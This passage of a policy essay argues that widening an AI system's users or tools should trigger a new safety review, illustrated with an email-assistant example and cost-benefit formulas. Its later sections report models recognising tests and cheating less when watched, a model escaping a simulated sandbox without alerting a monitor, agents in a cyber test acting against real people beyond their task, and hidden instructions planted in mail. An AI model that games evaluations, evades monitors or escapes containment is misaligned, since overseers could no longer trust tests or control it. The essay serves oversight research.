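Capability is a sensible trigger for reassessing the dangers these frameworks cover, because a model that cannot help anyone make a biological weapon does not gain that ability by reaching a hundred million users.

The number of users still affects the risk from a capable model. Suppose one person in a million would use it to attempt a mass attack. Among 10,000 users, there is about a 1% chance of at least one such person. Among 10 million, there would be ten on average, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 20,000. A developer's assessment of the safeguards for the smaller group may not hold for the larger one.

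### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", including whether they hack into other systems.
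2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that the commitments are voluntary. They provide for continuous monitoring, but none of the four layers calls for a new assessment when a system reaches more users or gains a new tool. An auditor could find that the controls work as intended without considering whether they would still work with ten times as many users.

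The original document gave no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can therefore widen access while its first audit is still under way.

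*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House also discussed a separate framework for frontier models with leading developers in August but has kept it private. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it addresses wider use.

### Comparing the triggers

The table shows whether each kind of change leads to a new assessment or an update of the old one.

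| Rule | More capable model | Changed safeguard | More users | New tools | Internal use | Who decides first | Must wider use wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | If compliance or purpose changes | If compliance changes | No | If compliance or purpose changes | Yes, on the same terms | Usually the provider | Yes, after a substantial modification, once the duties apply |
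| EU Code of Practice | Yes | If it undermines the justification | If use changes materially | Yes | Partly | Developer | Only for deliberate changes to the model |
| SB 53, and RAISE from 2027 | Yes | If the change is substantial | No | If the change is substantial | Separate assessments | Developer | Only until the developer publishes its report |
| Anthropic | Yes | In the next regular report | In the next regular report | In the next regular report | For some models | Company | No |
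| OpenAI, 2025 version | Yes | If earlier reports no longer apply | Not named | If significant | For major agents | Company | Yes, if the change triggers a review |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Yes | May reopen the safety case | No | If they add meaningful capabilities | For AI research | Company | Yes, at critical capability levels |
| White House Accord | Monitoring only | Monitoring only | No | Monitoring only | Monitoring only | Company, with an auditor | No |

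Rules for frontier models mostly require a new assessment when capability changes, while rules for high-risk systems depend more on the system's purpose. New tools and internal use also get more attention than one would expect if capability were the main trigger.

The clearest gap is growth in users. The Commission's power to designate a model can depend on how many users the model has, and the Code of Practice can cover a material change in use, but neither requires a new assessment before the user base grows. The EU's Digital Services Act already sets a firmer threshold for other technology. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can be designated under the Act, and must then assess their risks every year. They must also assess risks before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

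### Access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction.

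Anthropic said it wanted to release Mythos-class models broadly once it could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and that it planned to try new safeguards on a less capable model first. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4.7 with filters that block requests suggesting high-risk cyber use. Security professionals could apply for an exemption. Anthropic said that experience with these filters would help it work towards the broad release.

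This order was sensible because public use of a weaker model shows how people try to get past the filters, and mistakes do less damage. But success with Opus would be incomplete evidence that the filters are adequate for Mythos. Suppose people make 100,000 attempts a month to obtain a working cyberattack, and the filters stop 99%. Opus might give useful help in few of the remaining 1,000 attempts, while Mythos might produce real attacks in many of them. Attackers would also have more reason to keep trying with Mythos.

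In its April announcement, Anthropic did not set a failure rate that the safeguards had to meet or limit how quickly access could grow afterwards. It kept both decisions for itself. Continuing the restriction also had a downside, because organisations outside the programme could not use the model to find their own flaws.

### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working between conversations, on 29 September 2026. Each has its own cloud computer, and users decide which accounts it can reach and what it can do alone. The *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show that OpenAI first offered Dots to adults on its more expensive Pro and Business Premium plans. Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK did not have access, and the version for large organisations was off by default.

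OpenAI launched its always-on Dots agents less than a day after it delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, an existing model that OpenAI was now giving more freedom to act.

Access then grew in stages. In late October, some US users could start exchanging text messages with their Dots, and OpenAI cited extensive security testing of the messaging service. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* that the company was trying Dots on the $20-a-month Plus plan by 20 November. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers generally and to the European countries it had left out.

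*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave two reasons for the December expansion: work with Pro users had made Dots more reliable and capable, and its models had become more efficient. In the remarks Forlini quotes, OpenAI did not cite a new safeguard as a reason. Greater reliability should reduce some harms, such as buying the wrong item, but it does not show how well an agent resists hidden instructions in an email.

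The company also described its Pro subscribers as power users and eager early adopters. They are useful testers, but they may supervise an agent differently from people on a cheaper plan. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new ones.

OpenAI's framework could have required a review of the September launch, because always-on agents are a significant new feature. A lower price is less clearly a significant change in deployment. The Code of Practice could require an updated model report if opening Dots to Europeans materially changed how people used the model. Developers send these reports to the AI Office but do not have to publish them in full, so the public may not know whether OpenAI updated one.

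The efficiency gain could increase total harm. OpenAI said its newer GPT-6.2 Sol cost about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, so the same spending could cover about seven times as many of them. If use grew that much, harm per task would have to fall by about 86% to keep total harm from rising.

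## How an expansion review for AI could work

Most proposals for approving AI models would have a regulator decide whether a developer may train or release a model. They include much less about what should happen when people later use the model more widely.

### Existing proposals

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe: A Schematic for Approval Regulation of Frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the largest AI projects would need approval before large-scale training and again before deployment, with monitoring afterwards. Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), warn that simply copying drug approval would work badly for AI. The product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms, and several companies may share responsibility for one system. Wider use makes these problems worse, because a new use often involves another company building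 the model into a new product.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators could eventually approve the largest training runs in advance and then apply "release gate regulation" to the finished model. A regulator would authorise a high-risk model's deployment after independent tests. If the results fell short, it could require more tests, more safeguards or further training. The model would not go through this review again if its operating scope expanded after deployment.

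*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses separate approval requirements for training a model, offering it through the developer's servers, and publishing its parameters. Under this scheme, a developer that already sold online access would presumably need a second approval to publish the parameters, but it would not need one to sell online access to ten times as many customers.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI models to aircraft and called for a system like the FAA's. Outside evaluators would test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. Reversing a release would help if wider use went wrong, but the developer would not need permission to expand a model's use.

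In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Parekh (2026) explains in the newsletter post *AI* that under this law, developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and the government could stop a training run as well as a release.

#### The waiting period

Under the November outline, a developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and Parekh notes that it exempts safety and security work. Amodei said the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

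A waiting period would limit one kind of expansion, the use of a new AI model in its developer's own research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, add the wait to a forecasting model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

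Those figures measure delay, but a waiting period can also give evaluators time to find faults before a model starts writing research code. For that purpose, the length of the wait matters less than what happens when it ends. If it ends on a fixed date and no one has the power to extend it, the expansion can go ahead whatever the evaluators have found.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) goes further on internal use. It recommends written rules on who inside a company can use its most advanced systems and under what conditions, with tiers of access and two internal bodies to oversee them. The recommendations draw partly on rules for dangerous biological agents and new chemicals.

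| Proposal | What needs permission | Does wider use need a new decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Salvador | Large-scale training and deployment | No separate gate |
| Belfield | Large-scale training and deployment | No |
| Mark and Scher | Training, online access and publication of parameters | Only if the kind of release changes |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Release | No, but the government can reverse a release |
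| Amodei, November 2026 | Training and release | A wait before use in AI research |
| Stix and colleagues | Use inside the company | Yes, for internal access |

### A procedure for wider use

The procedure below combines ideas from these proposals and from the systems for drugs, devices, aircraft and driverless cars. No regulator or company uses it.

1. The company states the current operating scope, including who uses the system, which tools it has and how long it works without a check.
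2. It describes the proposed change in the same terms.
3. It lists the earlier evidence that should still count and explains why. A drug company does this when it argues that two diseases are closely related.
4. It tests the system in the wider setting, with the kinds of users, tasks and attackers the system will meet there.
5. It runs a limited trial that caps both the number of users and the damage one failure can do.
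6. The decider approves the change, refuses it or approves a smaller one, and sets limits on harm.
7. The company monitors the system and reports harms and near misses.
8. If harm passes a limit, the system returns to its narrower scope while the company investigates.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has applied the last step to its own work. In August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, well beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and set three conditions for resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs tests. By 1 October it had made those changes and could resume most of its testing. The institute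 both set the conditions and judged whether it had met them; a full expansion review would separate those roles for a change this serious.

#### The rule on safeguards

The central rule is that a company may submit a new safeguard as evidence, but the safeguard never changes the permitted scope by itself.

The rule should not delay safety improvements. If the scope stays the same, the company can install an urgent fix at once and send the decider a record afterwards, much as a device maker can add an urgent warning while the FDA reviews it. The record matters because a fix can also cause harm. For example, the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was carrying out a manoeuvre meant to make crashes safer.

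Some changes that look like safety fixes expand a system's scope. For example, a company might replace a user's approval of each message with an automatic filter. Even if the filter catches more mistakes than the user did, the system now works without supervision, so the company needs a review.

Developers have begun to tie wider use to better safeguards. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until the classifiers it uses to detect misuse improve, as Parekh reports. OpenAI's leaders have called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and would raise those limits only as safeguards are proven. Both policies are sensible but incomplete. Under the rule, better classifiers would be a reason for Anthropic to apply for a wider release. Someone would still have to decide who gets access, with which tools and how quickly.

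### Reviewing the email assistant

The company's email assistant is approved to draft mail for 10,000 people. The company wants it to send mail and make purchases for 10 million. Because sending mail and making purchases carry different risks, the company applies for approval to send mail first and leaves purchases for later.

The original users produced 36.5 million drafts in a year, at ten a day each, so the company has a precise estimate that the assistant makes a harmful mistake in one of every 10,000 business mail drafts. That estimate should hold for other office workers but may not hold for personal mail, and it doesn't cover attacks on an assistant that can send messages.

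For its new tests, the company runs its filter on old drafts with known mistakes. The filter catches 99% of them, which suggests that about one sent message in a million would be harmful. The company also hires testers to hide malicious instructions in incoming mail, and fixes the weaknesses they find. A different group then tries new attacks, because a filter adjusted to stop one set of attacks will do well against that set.

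The limited trial lets 20,000 members of the public send mail through the assistant for 60 days. They send 12 million messages. The company expects 12 of these to be harmful, but the trial finds 30, or 2.5 per million, because the filter works less well on personal mail. At that rate, an assistant with 10 million users would send 250 harmful messages a day instead of the expected 100.

Suppose the reviewer judges that the benefits justify no more than ten harmful messages a day. This is a value judgement, and no test can settle it. The reviewer also allows for luck. With 30 harmful messages in 12 million, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3.4 per million. The largest number of users is then

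users = daily harm limit / (messages per user per day × upper limit on harm per message),

which is 10 / (10 × 0.0000034), or a little over 290,000. The reviewer approves sending for 290,000 people. If the average rises above ten harmful messages a day over any week, users go back to approving each message themselves.

The company later builds a filter that halves the number of harmful messages and installs it immediately. The expected number falls from about seven a day to fewer than four, while the cap stays at 290,000 users. After a month, users have sent 87 million messages, of which 109 were harmful. The upper limit of the estimated rate is now about 1.5 per million, which would support roughly 670,000 users, so the company can apply to raise the cap. The filter therefore reduces harm for a month before it can lead to wider use.

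### Counting incident-free tasks

The company next wants the assistant to make purchases. If 20,000 trial users each make five purchases a month through it, the trial covers 100,000 purchases a month. As with aircraft engines, *T* tasks without an incident support a claim that the true incident rate is below about 3/*T*.

| Rate the company wants to rule out | Incident-free purchases needed | Time in the trial |
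|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Three months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 25 years |

Three months without a bad purchase would not rule out a rate of one bad purchase in 100,000. If 10 million people each made five purchases a month, that rate would produce 500 bad purchases a month.

The bound also assumes each task is an independent chance to fail, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake under the same conditions. Suppose a fault appears only on one day a year, when shops change their prices for a big sale. A three-month trial has a 75% chance of missing that day, however many purchases users make. The number of different situations in the trial therefore matters more than the number of purchases.

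Attackers also break the assumption, because they look for failures and repeat the ones that work. A trial with 20,000 users may attract few attackers, while a service with 10 million accounts offers them a much larger reward. The number of days without an incident is therefore weak evidence that the system can resist a determined attacker. The company needs expert testers to try to break the system, and it should report how much time and skill each successful attack took.

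Even one incident is too many when the risk is a rare catastrophe. Ruling out a one-in-a-billion event would take three billion incident-free tasks, and the event could happen during the trial. The reviewer therefore has to rely on evidence about what the system can do and on limits that hold even if it fails, such as the $200 monthly spending limit. If every account went wrong at once, 290,000 users could lose up to $58 million in a month, and 10 million users could lose up to $2 billion. The worst case grows with the number of users even though the limit per person stays the same, which is a reason to expand purchases more slowly than drafting.

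### When a model recognises a test

Test results are useful only if the system behaves similarly in real use. Test pilots expect the failure being tested, so their reactions are a poor guide to how airline pilots will react. An AI model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, may also behave differently during one.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of episodes of one pre-release test whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) had reported in June that Chinese models went from almost no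 evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave better in it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, such as when an agent meets a warning or a restriction. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A false description moved results in the opposite direction from a true one. Some models may therefore have done badly because they misunderstood what the test was for.

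Test results can also look too good. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative. They may fit OpenAI's findings, because the added line both identified the task as a test and hinted at what it measured.

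In an expansion review, the reviewer can check how well test results predict behavior in real use. The company already has real data from the narrower scope, so it can run its tests there and compare the results with ordinary use. If a model cheats in 7% of tests but 34% of comparable real tasks, the reviewer should not assume that a 2% rate in tests of the wider setting means a 2% rate in real use. The gap between tests and real use may also change in the wider setting, so the company still needs the limited trial, where the assistant handles real people's mail.

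#### Checking the monitors

More capable models may also be harder to catch through monitoring after approval. AISI tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of episodes, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the 45% figure does not estimate how often customers would see an escape.

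The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening faster than they had expected. If the email company replaces its model, it should test its monitors against the new one before relying on the old detection rate. Otherwise, reported harm could fall only because the monitors are missing more of it.

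### Who decides

A developer, an outside auditor and a regulator have different strengths, so the size and danger of a change could determine who reviews it.

| Decider | Main advantage | Main weakness | Changes it could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the system and can act at once | Gains from approving its own request | Urgent fixes, narrower use and small increases in users |
| Outside auditor | Has technical skill and some distance | May depend on the developer for fees and access | Larger increases, and new tools whose actions users can undo |
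| Regulator | Can refuse and enforce the refusal | May be slow and short of experts | Payments, access for children and major use in AI research |

A developer that could double its users without outside review might do so four times and end up with 16 times as many. The baseline for each request should therefore be the last scope that an outsider approved. The FDA treats small changes to a device the same way.

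Auditors need more than the company's summary. The safety lab Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. It wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo is becoming such an evaluator, so it has an interest in the outcome, but California's early reliance on Cruise's own account of its crash supports the point about access. The email assistant's auditor should be able to read users' complaints and choose its own sample of messages, with suitable privacy protection.

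Regulators have the power that auditors lack, but Mark and Scher say a US agency would need new authority from Congress. They think approval rules for AI could survive a free-speech challenge, but worry that normal rule-making is too slow for the technology. They also advise regulators to define exactly what an approval entitles a company to. For an expansion review, that means the approval should state when the company must return to narrower use. A company that accepted a cap of 290,000 users and a weekly harm limit would find it harder to argue later that it had a right to more.

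#### Changes agreed in advance

Reviewers could save time by approving a plan for growth, as the FDA does with predetermined change control plans. The email company's plan might let an auditor recalculate the user cap every month with the same formula, raising or lowering it as the result requires, up to a maximum of one million. The plan would not cover purchases, children's accounts or a new underlying model.

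Such a plan is consistent with the rule on safeguards because a lower rate of harm among real users would raise the cap, on terms an outsider had already approved, while installing a new filter would not. The plan would work best for gradual growth in familiar uses, where last month's results are a good guide to the next month's. It would be much less suitable for a new capability, since the company would have no results from real use to put into the formula.

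### The lack of mature tests

Drug regulators can draw on decades of experience with randomized trials, and aviation authorities on millions of hours of engine records, but AI has nothing comparable. Ziosi and colleagues find that scientists have no stable consensus on managing the risks of frontier models, that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that progress has outpaced several of developers' risk management practices. The institute wants to help develop standards but is not trying to impose requirements.

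This objection is serious for any review that promises a precise answer, but weaker against expanding in small steps. The FAA allowed the first 120-minute ETOPS flights before it had numerical reliability thresholds, and those flights gave airlines some of the experience they needed for longer routes. A trial of the email assistant could likewise provide experience for later expansions, and the company can count misdirected messages without a complete theory of how the model works.

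Unlike an engine, an AI model may be replaced within months, and some of the old model's record may not apply to the new one. Poor tests can also create false confidence, as did Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. Reviewers who approve an expansion should therefore list the dangers that the tests did not cover. If nobody can yet test whether an assistant will resist a determined attacker, the reviewer can let more people use it for drafting but still refuse to let it spend their money.

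## What an expansion review would cost and whether it would limit risk

An expansion review would hold back some uses that turn out to be safe and valuable. It could also make people trust an approved system too much, or send users to a competitor that nobody reviews. Most of the evidence on these drawbacks comes from drugs, medical devices and driverless cars.

### The cost of delay

The best measurements are for cancer drugs. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease because it improves a surrogate measure, before the company finishes the trials meant to confirm that patients benefit. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) studied 90 cancer indications approved this way from 2012 to 2020, including new uses for drugs already on sale. It estimated what early access gained for patients on Medicare, the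 US public insurance programme for people 65 and over.

About 179,000 patients gained a total of 76,164 years of life, an average of roughly five months each. Three approvals produced 68% of the gain, 41 produced none, and four shortened patients' lives. Sixteen of the 90 indications were no longer approved by late 2024. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. US analysts usually consider $100,000 to $150,000 good value.

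If everyone had been made to wait, patients would therefore have lost many more years of life than they gained, though for half the indications they would have lost nothing. The estimate may be too low, because the researchers assumed no gain where trials had not measured survival. It also leaves out quality of life.

*The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies* gives a much higher figure, a median of 79,920 years of life saved worldwide for each year sooner a drug arrives. But in all 27 trials chosen for the analysis, the drug had prolonged survival. The figure therefore measures the years of life lost by delaying drugs that work, whereas a reviewer has to decide before knowing which drugs will work.

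Early permission can also last too long. Among the breast cancer indications that Naci and colleagues studied, those where the drug did not help patients live longer kept their provisional status for an average of 36 months, compared with 16 months for those where it did. Most of the early users therefore took drugs that did not extend their lives. If a reviewer lets an AI company expand provisionally, the permission should lapse on a fixed date unless the company has produced the missing evidence.

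#### Driverless cars

The harm from delaying driverless cars depends on how much safer they are than the drivers they replace. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. A delay may therefore do much more harm in one city than in another.

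Washington, DC, shows how a city can lose safety benefits to a delay that produces no evidence. Its transport department missed a late-2022 deadline for a safety study. The city kept waiting for the study, and driverless taxis still could not carry the public there in March 2026. In the *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard*, advocates estimate that driverless cars would prevent about four deaths a year if they made up 10% of traffic. Their estimate applies Waymo's 85% reduction in injury crashes to the city's 52 road deaths in 2024. With the dashboard's estimate of 25 deaths for 2025, the figure would be about two.

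Longer forecasts are less reliable. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compared selling cars that were 10% safer than human drivers in 2020 with waiting until 2040 for nearly perfect ones. In its model, the early start saved 1.1 million lives by 2070 and the late one saved 580,000, largely because cars that drive more miles improve sooner. Consumers could not buy such cars in 2020, and a 20-year wait is far longer than a review that takes a few months. RAND also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, and Cruise's robotaxi business never recovered from its 2023 crash.

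### When waiting pays

Suppose waiting costs *b* in lost benefits each month and a review takes *m* months. The review has a probability *p* of finding a serious fault that would otherwise have caused a loss *L*, and the company then fixes it. Waiting pays when

*pL* > *bm*.

If driverless taxis would save four lives a year in Washington, a three-month review would result in one more death. If letting the email assistant make purchases would be worth $5 a month to each of its 10 million users, a three-month delay would cost them $150 million. In the worst case, every user would lose the full $200 monthly limit on their account, a total of $2 billion.

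| Expansion | Cost of waiting three months | Loss from the fault | Waiting pays if the chance of finding it is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis, fault soon noticed | 1 life | 2 lives | 50% |
| Driverless taxis, fault noticed late | 1 life | 10 lives | 10% |
| Email assistant making purchases | $150 million | $2 billion | 7.5% |

The first two rows differ only in how quickly someone would notice the fault and stop it. *L* is the harm the review prevents, so it is small when the company can detect a problem and withdraw the system within a day. A review is worth more when the harm would be sudden, hidden or permanent.

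The length of the review matters too, because testers may find most faults early. Suppose a fault in the taxis would kill ten people, and the chance of finding it is 6% in the first month, 2% in the second and 1% in the third. Each month of review leads to a third of a death on average. The first month prevents 0.6 deaths on average and the second only 0.2, so the reviewer should stop after one month. The full three months would lead to more deaths on average (1) than they prevented (0.9).

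Nobody knows *p* for a new AI system, and the company knows more than the reviewer about *b*. A limited trial helps with both problems by replacing guesses about the system's value and faults with data. It also gives some users the benefit straight away.

### Whether approval makes people less careful

An approval could increase risk if people read it as a promise of safety. Many Americans misread drug approvals this way. The Dartmouth's *Study finds drug misconceptions* (2011) describes a study of 2,944 randomly chosen adults, in which 39% thought the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs and 25% thought it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

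Professionals also make mistakes about FDA approval standards. *Pharmacists' Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards* found that 58% of pharmacists answered at least two questions about the standards correctly, compared with 27% of doctors in an earlier survey.

Wording can make the problem worse. The FDA labels promising drugs "breakthrough" when it wants to speed up their development. In *A Randomized Trial Testing US Food and Drug Administration "Breakthrough" Language* (2015), people read different descriptions of a lung cancer drug. About 25% of those who saw the word "breakthrough" or "promising" thought the drug was very effective, compared with 11% of those who saw only the facts, according to Fierce Pharma's news story about the trial, *JAMA*. Consultant360's *FDA's 'breakthrough drug' terminology confuses the public* reports that 31% of people who read the "breakthrough"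 version wrongly believed the drug was proven to save lives. That share was between 10% and 16% when the description included an explanation.

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 US patients labels for an imaginary AI smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Mentioning regulatory approval raised the chance that patients would trust the device by 19 percentage points. It also helped reduce their doubts, though this doesn't necessarily mean they would take less care.

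In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to choose between imaginary clinic visits in which AI diagnosed a rash. FDA approval and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group, each raised the chance that people would choose a visit by 11 percentage points. Certification by a respected private organization may therefore reassure people as much as a regulator's approval does, even if the organization's tests are less demanding. Performance had a larger effect, as people were 32 points more likely to choose an AI that outperformed specialists than one that did worse than a general practitioner.

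Certification does not always reassure people. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine handing inherited money to an automated investment adviser. Telling them that a reliable agency had certified the adviser had almost no effect on their trust or on how much they invested, while learning whether the investment had succeeded had a much larger effect. One possible explanation, which *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses, is that labels increase trust most for systems that people already find moderately trustworthy.

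In all these studies, participants reported beliefs or made hypothetical choices. None tracked whether users of an approved AI system checked its work less over time, and none tested whether officials relax once they have approved something. The risk is plausible, but its size is unknown. A reviewer can reduce it with little effort by stating the limits of the testing in the approval itself, for example "tested for drafting business mail, not tested against determined attackers". The "breakthrough" trial suggests that such explanations correct many misunderstandings, but not all.

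### How developers might respond

A developer that expects a review for every expansion has a reason to ask for a very broad scope at the start. Waymo's broad 2025 permit included conditions that its cars later handled badly. A reviewer could approve only the parts of the scope that the evidence supports, and let permission lapse for any part the developer doesn't use within a year. This works less well for a first release, when the reviewer has no data from real use and must rely on tests that the model may distinguish from real use.

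Comparing each request with the last scope that an outsider approved makes it harder to avoid review by splitting an expansion into small steps. But a developer can still spread growth across several measures. If a review starts when any measure rises by 10%, the developer could increase its users, the tasks per user and the unsupervised time per task by 9% each. Total unsupervised time would then rise by about 30% without a review. A limit on the total would prevent this, although someone would still have to decide which totals to limit.

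Developers might also postpone safety improvements that would trigger a review, as Boeing left a backup airspeed indicator out of the 737 MAX partly to avoid simulator training. The rule on safeguards removes most of this incentive, because a company can install a safeguard at once if the scope stays the same. But a company could still hold back a finished safeguard to strengthen its next application for a wider scope. Reviewers can discourage this by giving credit only for results from real use, which rewards companies for installing safeguards early.

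A harm limit may also lead a company to look less hard for harms, because each one it finds could reduce the number of users it is allowed to have. An auditor who chooses a separate sample of messages can find some harms the company missed. The auditor will still miss harms that leave no trace in the company's records, such as when a fraud victim never learns that an AI wrote the email.

### Open models and unreviewed competitors

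The last step of an expansion review, a return to narrower use, is impossible once a developer has published a model's parameters, because other people keep their copies even if the developer stops distributing the model. The reviewer therefore has to decide before publication, and *L* has to include whatever later users might do with the model.

Ball argued in 2025 that open models help science and competition, and that their benefits at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks at the time, though this could change. Ball also expected the cost of any given AI capability to fall about tenfold within a year. If so, reviewing the leading developers would mostly delay the spread of a dangerous capability. The delay could still be useful because it would let governments see in advance what many more people will soon be able to do.

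Competitors can weaken a review even if every model stays on its developer's own computers. Suppose a reviewer caps the email assistant, and the people it turns away can use a rival whose harm per message is twice as high. The cap increases total harm if more than half of them switch. In general, if the reviewed system's harm per use is *h* and the rival's is *k*, the cap backfires when the share who switch exceeds

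*h*/*k*.

If the rival is equally safe, the cap cannot increase harm, but it doesn't reduce harm either if everyone switches to the rival. A review therefore works best when it covers all the main competitors, and a strict cap on only the safest one may increase harm overall.

### Incumbents, expertise and voluntary restraint

Critics of licensing worry that the regulated companies would end up controlling it. Ball argues that such companies often shape the rules to suit their business, and that this need not involve corruption. Officials find it hard not to defer to a company that understands the technology much better than they do. Rules written for today's most advanced models can also come to cover smaller firms that cannot afford to comply, because models that advanced soon become ordinary.

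However, Ball does not think technology companies have recently lobbied much for rules that keep out competitors, and he sees a danger from other groups too. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could all press a central regulator to restrict AI that competes with them. Ball would have the government authorise several private bodies, which would compete to oversee developers. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Competition might bring in expertise that a government agency lacks, but the scheme is voluntary, so a developer could expand without review by staying out.

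People who think voluntary restraint has failed can point to the companies' own records, such as Anthropic's decision to drop its automatic pause. Mark and Scher note that the US government created the FAA in response to a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, and they argue that waiting for a disaster with AI could mean acting too late. They think developers should release frontier models only when the government can assure the public that the models are safe.

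Both sides have a point, and the choice between mandatory review and relying on markets and lawsuits depends partly on the kind of harm. Markets and lawsuits can correct a shopping assistant that buys the wrong shoes, but they offer little protection against a catastrophe that does more damage than the developer could pay for. The case for mandatory review is stronger for such catastrophes, even though it brings a risk of regulatory capture.

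An expansion review could favour incumbents if the law let existing services keep their current users without a review. A company with 500 million users would need no permission to stay that size, while a newcomer would need several approvals to reach it, even if its product were safer. A fairer law would give existing services a deadline to justify their current scope, and exempt very small ones unless their models posed a severe danger.
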